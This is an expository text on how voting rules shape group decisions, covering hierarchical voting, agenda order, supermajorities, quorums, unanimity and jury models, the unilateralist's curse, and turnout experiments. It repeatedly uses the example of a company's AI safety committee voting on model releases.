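Setting this equal to p and removing the trivial solutions 0 and 1 leaves 3p² − p − 1 = 0, which gives p = (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%. Challengers must start with more than that for their share to grow with each vote, so incumbents can keep power with just over 23%. Challengers who start with 70% fall to 57% after two votes, 20% after four and almost nothing after six.

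The challengers' 77% tipping point comes from the tie rule, and ties become rarer as groups grow. The tipping point is about 65% in groups of six and moves towards 50% in still larger groups, so 77% is not a general property of hierarchies.

Galam illustrates the threshold with a simulation of 16,384 people. The challengers lost with 52%, 69% and 76.07% support and won with 77.05%. The last two results partly reflect luck and make the threshold look sharper than it is, because Galam's own formula gives challengers about an even chance of winning at 76.07% and an 85% chance at 77.05%. In the run at 69%, every representative in the two tiers below the president supported the incumbents, so a president who listened only to them would have seen no opposition.

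A third party can benefit from ties even in groups of three. Suppose two large parties have 39% each and refuse to support each other, while a small party with 22% wins whenever a group contains one member of each party. The small party has 32% of the representatives after the first vote, about half after the second, about two thirds after the third, and almost all by the sixth. Three tiers, with 27 people at the bottom, are therefore enough to give the small party about a two-thirds chance of winning the presidency.

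Galam (2013), in *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting*, starts the small party at 6%, against 48% and 46% for the other two. If the small party wins every three-way tie, it is almost certain of the presidency by the tenth tier. The largest party wins the presidency instead if it lets the small party win the ties in the first five votes and takes them itself from the sixth vote on. If the largest party waits one vote longer, the small party already has 59% of the representatives and wins without winning any more ties.

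### Random groups and fixed opinions

Galam's thresholds depend on voters being grouped at random, but real groups tend to be offices, professions or regions whose members share opinions. If every bottom group were unanimous, the first vote would leave each side's share of support unchanged, and the hierarchy would behave as if it had one tier fewer. With groups of four, challengers with 70% support would then have a 57% chance of winning after three tiers, instead of 42%. Deliberate grouping has a much larger effect, as the example of the eight well-placed voters shows.

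Galam also explicitly assumes that each person belongs to one party and never changes sides, and he leaves out strategy and discussion between members. Suppose instead that everyone voting in a group of three, at every tier, switches sides with probability e. Near an even split, each tier's vote then multiplies the majority's lead by 1.5(1 − 2e). If e is above one in six, this factor is less than 1, and each extra tier brings the result closer to a coin toss. The model's main prediction would therefore fail if representatives were even moderately unreliable.

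Galam suggests that a threshold of this kind might help explain the sudden collapse of the communist parties of Eastern Europe. In his account, internal opposition grew unseen for decades until it crossed the critical level. He offers no membership figures to test the idea. An opposition with 70% support could also, for example, leave the party or demand a different rule instead of waiting for the next round of elections.

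### Influence and accuracy

Penrose's proposal for the United Nations had two stages of voting. A citizen decides the final outcome only if their vote decides the national election and their country's vote decides the vote in the assembly. If all votes are independent coin tosses, the citizen's chance of deciding the final outcome is the product of those two chances.

A member of a group of three is decisive half the time, so each of the 27 voters has a 1/8 chance (12.5%) of being decisive at all three tiers, compared with 15.5% in a direct vote. When groups are large, each additional tier reduces every voter's influence by about a fifth.

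Tiers can also weaken a resolute bloc, such as the 100 members of a body of 10,000 who win about 84% of direct votes. If the body is divided into 100 groups of 100, with one bloc member in each, the bloc's chance of winning falls to about 79%. If the bloc instead puts 20 members into each of five groups, it almost always wins those five but has no influence in the others, and its chance falls to 69%. Spreading out therefore works better when the other voters are undecided. A bloc facing united opponents has to concentrate its members. It needs 51 in each of 51 groups, or 2,601 people, and would lose every group if it spread them evenly.

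Böttcher and Kernell compare hierarchical and direct voting as ways of finding a correct answer. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if each voter is independently right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. They prove that a direct vote is always more accurate than a hierarchical one when all voters are equally competent and better than chance. If each of 27 people is right 60% of the time, a direct vote gets the right answer 85.5% of the time, compared with 80.3% when they vote through three tiers of groups of three. For large two-tier bodies, accuracy is lowest when the number of groups equals the number of people in each group. This arrangement also lets the smallest minority win.

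Uneven turnout can reverse the ranking and make the hierarchy more accurate than a direct vote. In one of their examples, three groups have five members each. Three members vote in each of the first two groups, and all five vote in the third. If voters in the first two groups are right 90% of the time and those in the third 10%, the hierarchy is right about 95% of the time and a direct vote about 68%. The hierarchy gives each group one vote however many of its members take part, so the third group's higher turnout gives it no extra weight.

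The example proves that a reversal is possible, but people who are wrong 90% of the time look more like opponents with different aims than poorly informed colleagues. Böttcher and Kernell find that direct voting is still better if competence is the same everywhere and only turnout differs. Their comparison also assumes a correct answer that everyone would accept, and there may not be one when directors disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

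### Choosing the order of votes

A board may have more than two options for a new model, such as holding it, releasing it to a restricted set of users, or releasing it fully. If the directors vote on the options two at a time, the person who sets the order of the votes can sometimes choose the winner. Suppose the nine directors form three equal blocs.

| Bloc of three directors | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
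|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hold | Restricted release | Full release |
| Gradual | Restricted release | Full release | Hold |
| All-or-nothing | Full release | Hold | Restricted release |

The all-or-nothing directors might believe that a restricted release gives a few customers an unfair advantage without removing much of the danger. Six directors prefer holding over restricted release, six prefer restricted over full release, and six prefer full release over holding. These preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to one of the others.

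Under ordinary committee procedure, a term Miller uses following the economist Duncan Black, the board votes between two options and then between the winner and the third. If directors vote sincerely, backing whichever of the two options they prefer, the option that enters last always wins. For example, if holding enters last, restricted release beats full release and then loses to holding. The cautious bloc can therefore get its first choice with a third of the votes if it can get the board to consider holding last.

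Directors who look ahead will vote differently. If holding comes last, they can foresee that it would beat restricted release but lose to full release. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between holding and full release. The gradual directors like holding least, so they vote for full release even though they prefer a restricted one. Full release wins both votes by six to three.

| Option considered last | First vote | Winner if directors vote sincerely | Winner if directors look ahead |
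|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Restricted against full | Hold | Full release |
| Restricted release | Full against hold | Restricted release | Hold |
| Full release | Hold against restricted | Full release | Restricted release |

Setting the order still gives a bloc power when voters look ahead, but the best order changes. The cautious bloc should now put restricted release last. If it puts holding last because it expects everyone to vote sincerely, it gets full release, its worst outcome. This happens even if only the gradual bloc looks ahead.

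The cautious and gradual blocs would both prefer a restricted release to that result. They could get it if the cautious directors promised to back restricted release over holding in the final vote. But when that vote came, the cautious directors would do better to break the promise, so the deal, like a binding caucus, works only if directors keep to it against their own preferences.

Many legislatures restrict the order in which members can vote on the options. Under the amendment procedure that Miller describes in English-speaking countries, members vote first on changes to a proposal and then on whether to adopt it, so the status quo always comes last. His example is a 1950s American bill to provide federal aid for education. Representative Powell proposed an amendment denying the money to states with segregated schools. The amendment passed, but the amended bill failed. With the cyclic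 preferences Miller assumes, members who looked ahead would have rejected the amendment and passed the original bill.

Much of continental Europe uses a successive procedure, in which members accept or reject one option at a time. If the directors on the nine-member board voted sincerely, they would reject whichever option came first, because only three of them rank it highest. If they looked ahead, a majority would accept it. For instance, if full release came first, they would know that rejecting it leads to holding, and six of them prefer full release to holding.

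All of this depends on the cycle. Miller shows that under ordinary committee procedure, an option that beats every other in a direct comparison wins whatever the order of the votes. If the all-or-nothing directors ranked restricted release second instead of last, it would beat both alternatives by six to three and so win in any order. This may be more common than a cycle, because the three options range from caution to openness, and people who favour one end usually prefer the middle to the other end. A board with a cycle could easily miss it, because it would vote on only two of the three pairs and its minutes would record two clear majorities.

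## Supermajorities, quorums and the default outcome

A minority that cannot choose its seats or set the order of votes may still get its way if the rules require more than a majority. Suppose a company's safety committee has seven members, who all vote yes or no on releasing a model. If release needs k yes votes, any 8 − k members can block it, so each additional yes vote required lowers the number of members needed to block by one.

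| Votes needed, of seven | Members who can block | Splits that pass, of 128 | Power to act | Chance of passing if each member favours release with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | 3 | 29 | 23% | 85% |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 6% | 58% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% | 21% |

The power to act is Coleman's measure, which treats all 128 ways the committee can vote as equally likely. A committee whose members mostly favour release would approve more releases, as the last column shows, but even it would approve only about one in five under a unanimity rule.

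A veto is also worth less than it seems. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) shows that a member's chance of being decisive equals twice the product of their power to prevent action and the body's power to act. Under simple majority, each of the seven members has a 31% power to prevent action and is decisive in 31% of votes. Under unanimity, the power to prevent action is 100%, but each member is decisive in only 1.6% of votes. Somebody else has nearly always blocked the proposal already, so a veto matters most to a member who is often the only one opposed.

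### The same threshold with opposite defaults

If every committee decision needs a two-thirds majority, or five votes, any three members can keep the default in place. The table compares a company that releases no model without the committee's approval with one that releases every model unless the committee votes to stop it.

| Members who favour release | No release without approval | Release unless stopped |
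|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Hold | Hold |
| 3 or 4 | Hold | Release |
| 5 to 7 | Release | Release |

When three or four of the seven members favour release, neither side has the five votes it needs, so the default decides the outcome. This happens in 70 of the 128 possible splits. The default decides 112 splits if the threshold is six votes, 126 if it is unanimity, and none if it is a simple majority of four. The higher the threshold, the more the choice of default matters compared with the members' views.

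Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* discusses an objection based on May's theorem, which proves that only majority rule meets four conditions on group decisions. One condition is neutrality, meaning that if every voter's preference were reversed, the result would reverse too. A two-thirds threshold isn't neutral, because a vote of 4 to 3 for release and a vote of 4 to 3 against it both leave the default in place. The objection is strong when a dangerous release and a needless delay are equally bad, but much weaker for a committee that fears a dangerous release more, provided that its default is to wait.

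On a seven-member board where everyone votes, "no release without five approvals" has the same effect as "release unless three members object". *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) calls the second a submajority rule, meaning one that lets a minority change the status quo. One of its examples is the right of one fifth of the members present in either house of Congress to force a roll-call vote. The two wordings can give different results when members are absent. If two members are ill and the other five favour release by 4 to 1, the first wording blocks release because there are only four approvals, while the second allows it because there is only one objection. A company that wants to err towards caution should therefore require approvals instead of counting objections.

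### Two thirds of what?

The base of a threshold (votes cast or all members) can matter more than the fraction. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, considers a body of 100 in which only 51 members attend and vote. A majority of the votes cast is 26. Raising the fraction to two thirds increases the threshold to 34, while requiring a majority of all members increases it to 51.

The United States Senate had 34 members when it passed the Twelfth Amendment to the Constitution by 22 votes to 10. The amendment became part of the Constitution with more than two thirds of the votes cast in the Senate, although 22 was one vote short of two thirds of all senators.

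If the threshold is a share of all members, each absence has the same effect as a vote against. In a body of 300 with a two-thirds threshold, a proposal needs 200 votes. If only 210 members (70%) attend, 11 of them (about 5%) can block it.

| Members attending, of 300 | Noes that block if the base is all members | Noes that block if the base is votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 101 | 101 |
| 270 | 71 | 91 |
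| 240 | 41 | 81 |
| 210 | 11 | 71 |
| 199 | none needed | 67 |

A third base is the members present. The US Senate approves treaties by two thirds of the senators present, so a senator who is present but does not vote counts against the treaty, and an absent senator does not. India's parliament combines two bases for most constitutional amendments, requiring a majority of all members of each house and two thirds of those who vote. The two-thirds test is the harder one to pass when more than 75% of members vote, and the majority test is harder when fewer do.

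Conflicts of interest have the same effect as absences. Vermeule describes an American appeals court with ten judges that needed a majority of all ten to rehear a case. Only eight were available, and the request failed although five of them supported it. If two members of the safety committee had to step aside because they owned shares in a competitor, a five-vote threshold would give each of the other five a veto. Several American appeals courts avoid this by leaving disqualified judges out of the total when they calculate a majority.

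Unclear rules about the base also give power to whoever interprets them. In the Philippine Senate in 2004, nine senators voted for a minority bloc's resolution, none voted against it and nine abstained. The bloc declared victory, but the Senate's president counted the abstentions as opposition, called the result a tie and ruled that the resolution had failed.

### Winning by staying away

Suppose the safety committee decides by a majority of votes cast, with a quorum of five. Four members favour release and three oppose it. If all seven attend, release passes by 4 to 3. If the three opponents stay away, the committee has no quorum and the vote is invalid. The quorum therefore lets three members block release, just as a five-vote threshold would.

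If only one of the three attends and votes no, there is a quorum and release passes by 4 to 1. If that member had stayed away, the meeting would have lacked a quorum and could not have approved the release. A boycott therefore needs discipline, because one member who attends out of a sense of duty can ruin it.

Opponents can't block a release by staying away if the committee counts only votes cast and has no quorum, because their absence turns a 4 to 3 result into 4 to 0. If release requires yes votes from five of the seven members, opponents can block it equally well by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

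The method of counting a quorum matters too. Until 1890, the House of Representatives counted only members who voted towards its quorum, so members could prevent it from acting by staying silent in their seats. Speaker Thomas Reed then ruled that members who were present but silent also counted. After that, opponents had to leave the chamber to break a quorum. Vermeule also describes a walkout in Texas, where a legislative chamber of 150 needed 100 members for a quorum. By leaving, 51 dissenters stopped a majority party of 88 from acting, but they soon returned because their absence was hurting them politically. The members of a private committee would face less public pressure to return.

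Lowering the quorum makes it harder for a minority to block a vote by staying away, but easier for it to pass a measure by surprise while others are absent. In a body of 100 with a quorum of 51, a vote of 26 to 25 can pass a measure that 74 members oppose. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham was not very worried about this, because the majority could come back the next day and reverse the decision. Vermeule replies that some decisions are hard to undo in practice, including those that reveal information to the public. Releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it, is one such decision, because the majority could not recall the copies.

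A decision may survive even if members can reverse it. If 24 of the 49 absentees dislike the new measure but would rather keep it than reopen the question, the vote to repeal it ties at 50 to 50 and fails. Requiring a majority of all members prevents such surprises, and Vermeule compares this requirement to buying insurance. The drawback is that a majority with poor attendance can no longer pass its own measures.

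Counting absences as noes also lets members help defeat a proposal without openly opposing it. Bentham condemned absence as a way to escape responsibility. Vermeule thinks it can be useful when the people who would punish members for their votes represent a narrow interest. A committee member who fears the chief executive might block a dangerous release by missing the vote, but absence would also protect a member who blocked a safe release to help a rival project.

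### What high thresholds prevent and what they cost

Vermeule points to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, for the classic comparison of majority and supermajority rules. They ask what rule people would choose before knowing which votes they will lose. A low threshold exposes people to harmful decisions by others. Raising the threshold reduces this harm, which disappears under unanimity because everyone can refuse, but it also increases the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. The best threshold minimises the combined burden of harm and decision-making, and a bare majority has no special status in the argument.

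Their argument is about protecting people who have a vote, but seven members of a company committee could unanimously approve a release that harms millions of people who don't have one. For a safety committee, the better argument for a high threshold is that some mistakes are irreversible.

Suppose half of the models that come before the committee are safe. Each member privately judges whether a model is safe and votes according to that judgment. Each member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

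| Votes needed to release | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of holding back a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.47% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 79% |

Five votes is the best threshold if releasing an unsafe model is between 4 and 64 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Six is best between 64 and 1,024 times, and unanimity is best only above that. An irreversible disaster could justify a ratio that high, but a limited release that the company can withdraw within hours probably would not.

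High thresholds obstruct precautions as well as releases, and they are hard to remove. If every decision in a seven-member body needs six votes, two members can block any change to the rule itself. If a simple majority can adopt the six-vote rule, four members could use it to entrench their own preferences, because a later majority of four or five with different views could not repeal it.

A member whose vote is needed can hold out for a concession. If six members support a proposal that needs five votes, the other five can pass it without a member who asks for too much. Under unanimity, they have to grant the concession or drop the proposal. A holdout also needs something to bargain over, and Coleman argued that the consequences of most collective decisions are fixed in advance, which would leave little to trade. That claim seems too strong for a company, where a member could demand money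 for a favoured team or a seat on another committee.

A determined minority can also win without making an explicit demand. *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2007) models a group that must choose between two options and whose members all consider failure to agree the worst result. Each member either backs one option or stays neutral, which counts as support for both. An option is eligible if it reaches the required supermajority, and if both are eligible the group picks one at random. Members who feel strongly enough back their favourite, while the rest stay neutral to avoid a failure to agree.

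An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own choice. There is always an equilibrium in which the majority is the more stubborn side. There is also one in which the minority is more stubborn if the threshold is below unanimity, the minority's expected share is large enough to block, and the group is large enough. In any such equilibrium, the minority's option wins more often than the majority's. Eliaz and his co-authors calculate that groups of eight to ten are large enough in reasonable cases.

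Raising the threshold further doesn't reliably help the minority, because it can block more easily but also needs more votes to win. Under unanimity, the equilibrium that favours the minority may not exist. The model suits a committee choosing between two responses to an emergency. It suits a release vote less well, because when the default is to wait, cautious members get what they want if the committee fails to agree.

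### How unanimity can produce more mistakes

The error rates for the seven-member committee assume that members vote according to their own judgment. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed why jurors might not do so when a conviction must be unanimous. Each juror in their model has some private evidence. Because a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction, a juror's vote affects the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. If the others are voting on their own evidence, their agreement is strong evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence may still do better to vote to convict.

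The same reasoning applies if all seven members of the safety committee must approve a release. Suppose one member judges a model unsafe. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other six approve. When each judgment is right 80% of the time, a judgment of "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by four and a judgment of "unsafe" divides them by four. Six judgments of "safe" and one of "unsafe" therefore turn even odds into 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of safety. She should approve the release unless she thinks an unsafe release is more than 1,024 times as bad as holding back a safe model.

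If everyone always reasoned this way, all seven would approve everything and their approvals would carry no information. In equilibrium, members who judge the model safe always approve it, and those who judge it unsafe sometimes approve it too. Members in the second group approve about 35% of the time if all seven consider an unsafe release nine times as bad as a needless delay.

| Rule and behaviour | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of holding back a safe model |
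|---|---|---|
| Five votes, members follow their own judgment | 0.47% | 15% |
| Unanimity, members follow their own judgment | 0.001% | 79% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 0.58% | 62% |

With a five-vote threshold, members do best by following their own judgment, so strategic voting doesn't change the first row. Unanimity with strategic voting is worse than the five-vote rule on both measures. A larger committee would not solve the problem. Under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant never falls to zero, however large the jury, a result that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox". In this example, the chance of releasing an unsafe model would rise towards 0.84% as the committee grew.

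Real people may not reason this way, although *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that many participants under a unanimity rule voted to convict against their own evidence.

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replies that the model leaves out mistrials and discussion, which are both features of real trials. He shows that when either is included, jurors can do best by voting on their own impression of the evidence under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then outperforms every other rule.

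If conviction and acquittal both require unanimity, a lone dissenter causes a mistrial whichever verdict the other jurors want. A juror who assumes their vote matters therefore can't conclude from this that the others see guilt, and so has less reason to override their own evidence.

Discussion works by pooling the evidence. If the seven committee members honestly share their judgments before voting, and all consider an unsafe release nine times as bad as a delay, they will all vote to release whenever at least five judge the model safe. A unanimity rule then has the same error rates as the five-vote rule.

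Coughlan's reply is persuasive for juries, but it applies to a safety committee only if a split vote works like a mistrial and members have similar attitudes to risk. A split vote that simply leaves the model unreleased works like an acquittal, though the company could imitate a mistrial by ordering new tests and another vote after any split. If attitudes to risk differ, members may not discuss the evidence honestly. Suppose one member considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and so wants six favourable judgments, while the others want five. A colleague who privately judges the model unsafe might then claim the opposite to win her over. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) quotes Feddersen's later view that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

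Outside pressure can also produce unanimity. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that when somebody may have captured a whole panel of judges, a unanimous conviction can deserve less trust than one with some dissent. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. If a company's committee has never recorded a dissent, the company could benefit from finding out why.

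### The unilateralist's curse

Coleman's measure also covers rules under which one person can act for everybody. Leech gives the example of a fire alarm that any member of a group can raise. In a group of seven, 127 of the 128 possible yes-no splits lead to action. In another of his examples, any one farmer beside a stream can pollute it, but stopping the pollution would probably take a majority.

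AI developers who can each release a dangerous model are in a similar position. Suppose five of them independently assess the same kind of unsafe system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. With ten developers it is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In its model, everyone wants what is best for all and nobody's estimates are biased, but harmful actions still happen too often because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the group. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who introduced a few rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

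The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something good, as with a veto. The table shows both versions for five judges who each misjudge 5% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones.

| Approvals needed, of five | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of holding back a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
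| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures depend heavily on the judges making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that a flaw in a shared safety test misleads all five 4% of the time, and that separate mistakes raise each judge's total error rate to 5%. The chance that at least one releases an unsafe model falls to about 9%, but the chance that all five approve it rises to at least 4%. Shared evidence therefore weakens the curse but removes most of the protection that unanimity seems to offer.

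Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel the bias. They could pool their information, or demand a more favourable estimate before acting. The required estimate rises with the number of people who could act. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that even letting the tallest person decide would help. In the example of the five developers, this would cut the chance of a dangerous release from 22.6% to 5%. A more practical option is for people to follow the decision of a group or an existing institution, even if they still disagree with it.

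Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already solve the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later tests are designed to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says that future AI combines all three. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general policy of restraint, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. The objection is stronger against a general rule than against one limited to irreversible releases, because the long record of mostly beneficial dissent contains few cases in which one mistake could have harmed everyone.

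### One no-go and the cost of false alarms

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a rocket launch rule under which one "no-go" stops the launch. The five developers face the opposite situation. If each of seven stations wrongly reports a problem 5% of the time, the launch rule delays 30% of safe launches.

Holding up some safe launches may be reasonable if the delays are short. If every hold lasts a week and the stations then check again independently, the average delay to a safe launch is less than half a week. But repeated polls also give a dangerous launch more chances to pass, so a new vote should be held only after new tests or repairs, not just after more time has passed.

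Letting a single "no-go" block a decision makes most sense when each person has different information. The engineer watching the fuel system may be the only one who knows about a leak, and "go" reports from six other stations provide no information about it. On an AI safety committee, one member might be the only person qualified to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A five-vote threshold would let colleagues who had not examined the danger overrule that member. If all seven members have read the same report but weigh it differently, a single veto adds less protection and gives control to the most nervous member.

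According to Armstrong, members who can each stop a good project should rate its benefits above their own estimates. The same correction leads Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors to convict against their own evidence. It makes sense under a unanimity rule when everyone has comparable information, but it would be a disastrous mistake for the engineer who alone knows about the leak. In the seven-member example, the correction lowers the expected loss from mistakes by about 15% compared with members always following their own judgment, while changing to a five-vote rule lowers it by about three quarters.

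Coleman noted that false alarms are hard for groups to restrain, because one person can raise an alarm but stopping that person takes collective action. Punishing false alarms would discourage genuine ones too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's andon cord, which any production-line worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. They also warn against judging a safety system by how often it stops things, and say the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

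A veto inside one company does not stop another company from releasing a model. If all five developers adopted a veto that cut each one's chance of releasing an unsafe model from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one such release would fall from 22.6% to 4.9%. Adding a sixth developer with no veto and a 5% chance would raise it to 9.7%.

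## Experiments on minorities, turnout and voting rules

Calculations of minority control rest on assumptions about how people behave. A small faction gains influence if its opponents don't vote, and a unanimity rule loses much of its value if members approve things they privately doubt. Experiments with paid volunteers, usually students, can test these assumptions one at a time.

### Who stays at home

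In *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024) ran online elections with 168 students at Osaka University. Each election had two candidates and three groups of voters. The students made up one group, of 7 or 21 people, and computers played the other two. A group's weight equalled its size, and a candidate needed a majority of the total weight to win. Under the winner-take-all rule, all of a group's weight went to the candidate who got more of its votes. Under the proportional rule, the group's weight was split between the candidates in proportion to their votes within it.

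A student earned 1,000 points if her candidate won, whether or not she had voted. Voting cost a random amount between 0 and 200 points. She chose the most she would pay before she learned the cost. One point was worth one yen, and the average student took home about $28. Everyone played 18 combinations of group sizes and levels of support under each rule.

A voter who cares only about her earnings should vote if it costs her less than 1,000 points times the probability that her vote decides the election. Since voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 200 points, turnout should be five times that probability. The theory usually predicts higher turnout on the smaller side, because an extra vote matters when the other votes are tied or the voter's own side is one vote behind, and the smaller side is more often behind.

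The students did the opposite.

| Students' group | Rule | Predicted turnout, minority and majority | Observed turnout, minority and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 voters, 35% support the minority candidate | Winner-take-all | 37% and 30% | 18% and 44% |
| | Proportional | 44% and 33% | 22% and 52% |
| 7 voters, 35% support the minority candidate | Winner-take-all | 55% and 46% | 23% and 53% |
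| | Proportional | 63% and 48% | 18% and 54% |
| 21 voters, 10% support the minority candidate, who leads in the other groups | Winner-take-all | 28% and 14% | 7% and 29% |
| | Proportional | 75% and 25% | 10% and 46% |

Hizen and colleagues call the low turnout of the minority the Titanic effect, after people leaving a sinking ship, and the high turnout of the majority a bandwagon effect. They tested both in the 13 combinations that had a majority and a minority. The Titanic effect was statistically significant in 10 of them under winner-take-all and 11 under the proportional rule, while the bandwagon effect was significant in only 4 and 6, respectively.

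These differences are large enough to change results. In the group of seven with 35% support for the minority candidate, the majority would cast about 1.5 votes for each minority vote at the turnout predicted under winner-take-all, but more than four at the observed turnout. When the minority was outnumbered both in its own group and overall, its expected earnings, calculated from the students' actual choices, were 23% below the prediction under winner-take-all and 38% below it under the proportional rule. The majority's were 14% and 25% above the prediction, respectively.

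The last two rows of the table show the most damaging mistake. The few students who backed the candidate unpopular in their own group turned out only slightly more under the proportional rule than under winner-take-all, even though the proportional rule made their votes unusually influential. If four opponents in a group of 21 vote, one vote against them moves a fifth of the group's weight, or 4.2 of the 63 units in the election, under the proportional rule and nothing under winner-take-all. These students also had many allies in other groups, because the two candidates had equal support across the whole electorate.

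Being outnumbered in their own group seems to have discouraged students more than being outnumbered in the whole electorate did. Being on the smaller side of their group lowered their turnout by about six percentage points relative to the theory's prediction, with a further drop as that side shrank. Being on the smaller side of the electorate lowered it by about two points, too little to distinguish from zero. But the screen showed students each candidate's support only in their own group, so they may have just reacted to the numbers they saw. The comparison between the two rules is also imperfect, because the computer voters followed different strategies under each.

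In the network model of Landgren and colleagues, minorities win because complacent majority voters abstain. The results from the Osaka students offer little support for that explanation. Minority voters were dejected, as the model allows, but majority voters turned out more than self-interest required. Other experiments mostly had similar results. Hizen and colleagues cite one by Großer and Schram (2010), in which majority voters turned out more often and opinion polls widened the gap. They also cite one by Agranov and co-authors (2018), in which people were more likely to vote if they expected to win. However, Levine and Palfrey (2007) found higher turnout on the smaller side.

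### Juries under majority and unanimity rules

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory of strategic jury voting. They placed people on juries of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity to convict, and varied whether the jurors deliberated. Each juror had some private information about the defendant's guilt.

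Under a unanimity rule, many jurors voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that unanimity leads to more convictions of innocent defendants than majority rule, but in the experiment it led to fewer.

The researchers could explain both findings with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, make them less often when they would lose more, and allow for the mistakes of others. In the seven-member safety committee, for example, errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose each member accidentally votes the wrong way 5% of the time and nobody adjusts for this.

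| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe models released, without and with slips | Safe models held back, without and with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes, members follow their own judgment | 0.47% and 0.88% | 15% and 20% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 0.58% and 0.59% | 62% and 72% |

Slips nearly double the unsafe releases under the five-vote rule, because most members intend to vote no, so slips mostly turn no votes into yes votes. Under unanimity, strategic members already vote to approve an unsafe model almost half the time, so slips in each direction roughly cancel out. Unanimity therefore becomes the safer rule, though it holds back even more of the safe models.

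*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a higher standard of proof than earlier work, reports that strategic voting occurs in experiments with simultaneous votes, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. If committee members who judge a model unsafe approve it half as often as the theory predicts, and nobody votes by mistake, a unanimity rule releases only 0.05% of unsafe models but holds back 72% of safe ones. In practice, unanimity may therefore block more unsafe models than the theory predicts, and more safe ones too.

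### Cumulative voting

Some voting rules are meant to give an outnumbered group a share of the decisions while treating every voter equally. Under cumulative voting, a voter has as many votes as there are seats to fill and may put several on one candidate. About 10% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, elect their boards this way.

Suppose shareholders elect seven directors at once and a faction holds 30 of 100 shares. The faction has 7 × 30 = 210 votes and can give 105 to each of two candidates. To win six seats, the other shareholders would need more than 105 votes for each of six candidates, or over 630 in total. They have only 490, so the faction is certain of two seats. If shareholders could cast only one vote per share for each candidate, the holders of the other 70 shares could win all seven seats.

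A faction can guarantee itself a seat if it casts more than 1/(K + 1) of the votes when K seats are open. This threshold is 12.5% for seven seats, 25% for three and 50% for one, so a company can remove the minority's advantage by electing its directors one at a time.

Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, tested cumulative voting on 208 people, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College. A majority of four faced a minority of two or three in elections for two or four seats. Each member of a side earned 400 points if their side won every seat, and proportionally fewer if it won only some. Anyone who voted lost a random amount, up to 100 points. Each person played 15 rounds under each of four combinations of voting rule and number of seats. Under the ordinary rule, everyone who voted gave one vote to each of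 their side's candidates.

| Majority and minority | Seats | Rise in minority turnout under cumulative voting | Predicted rise in minority's share of seats | Observed rise in minority's share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 23.6 points | 31 points | 15.8 points |
| 4 and 2 | 4 | 14.9 points | 27 points | 19.9 points |
| 4 and 3 | 2 | 8.7 points | 30 points | 19.5 points |
| 4 and 3 | 4 | 6.5 points | 30 points | 21.7 points |

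The minority voted more and won more seats in every case, though its average share of seats was always below half. Its gains fell short of the predictions mainly because the majority kept voting. In theory, many majority members should have stayed home under cumulative voting, but their turnout clearly fell only in the contest of four against three for two seats.

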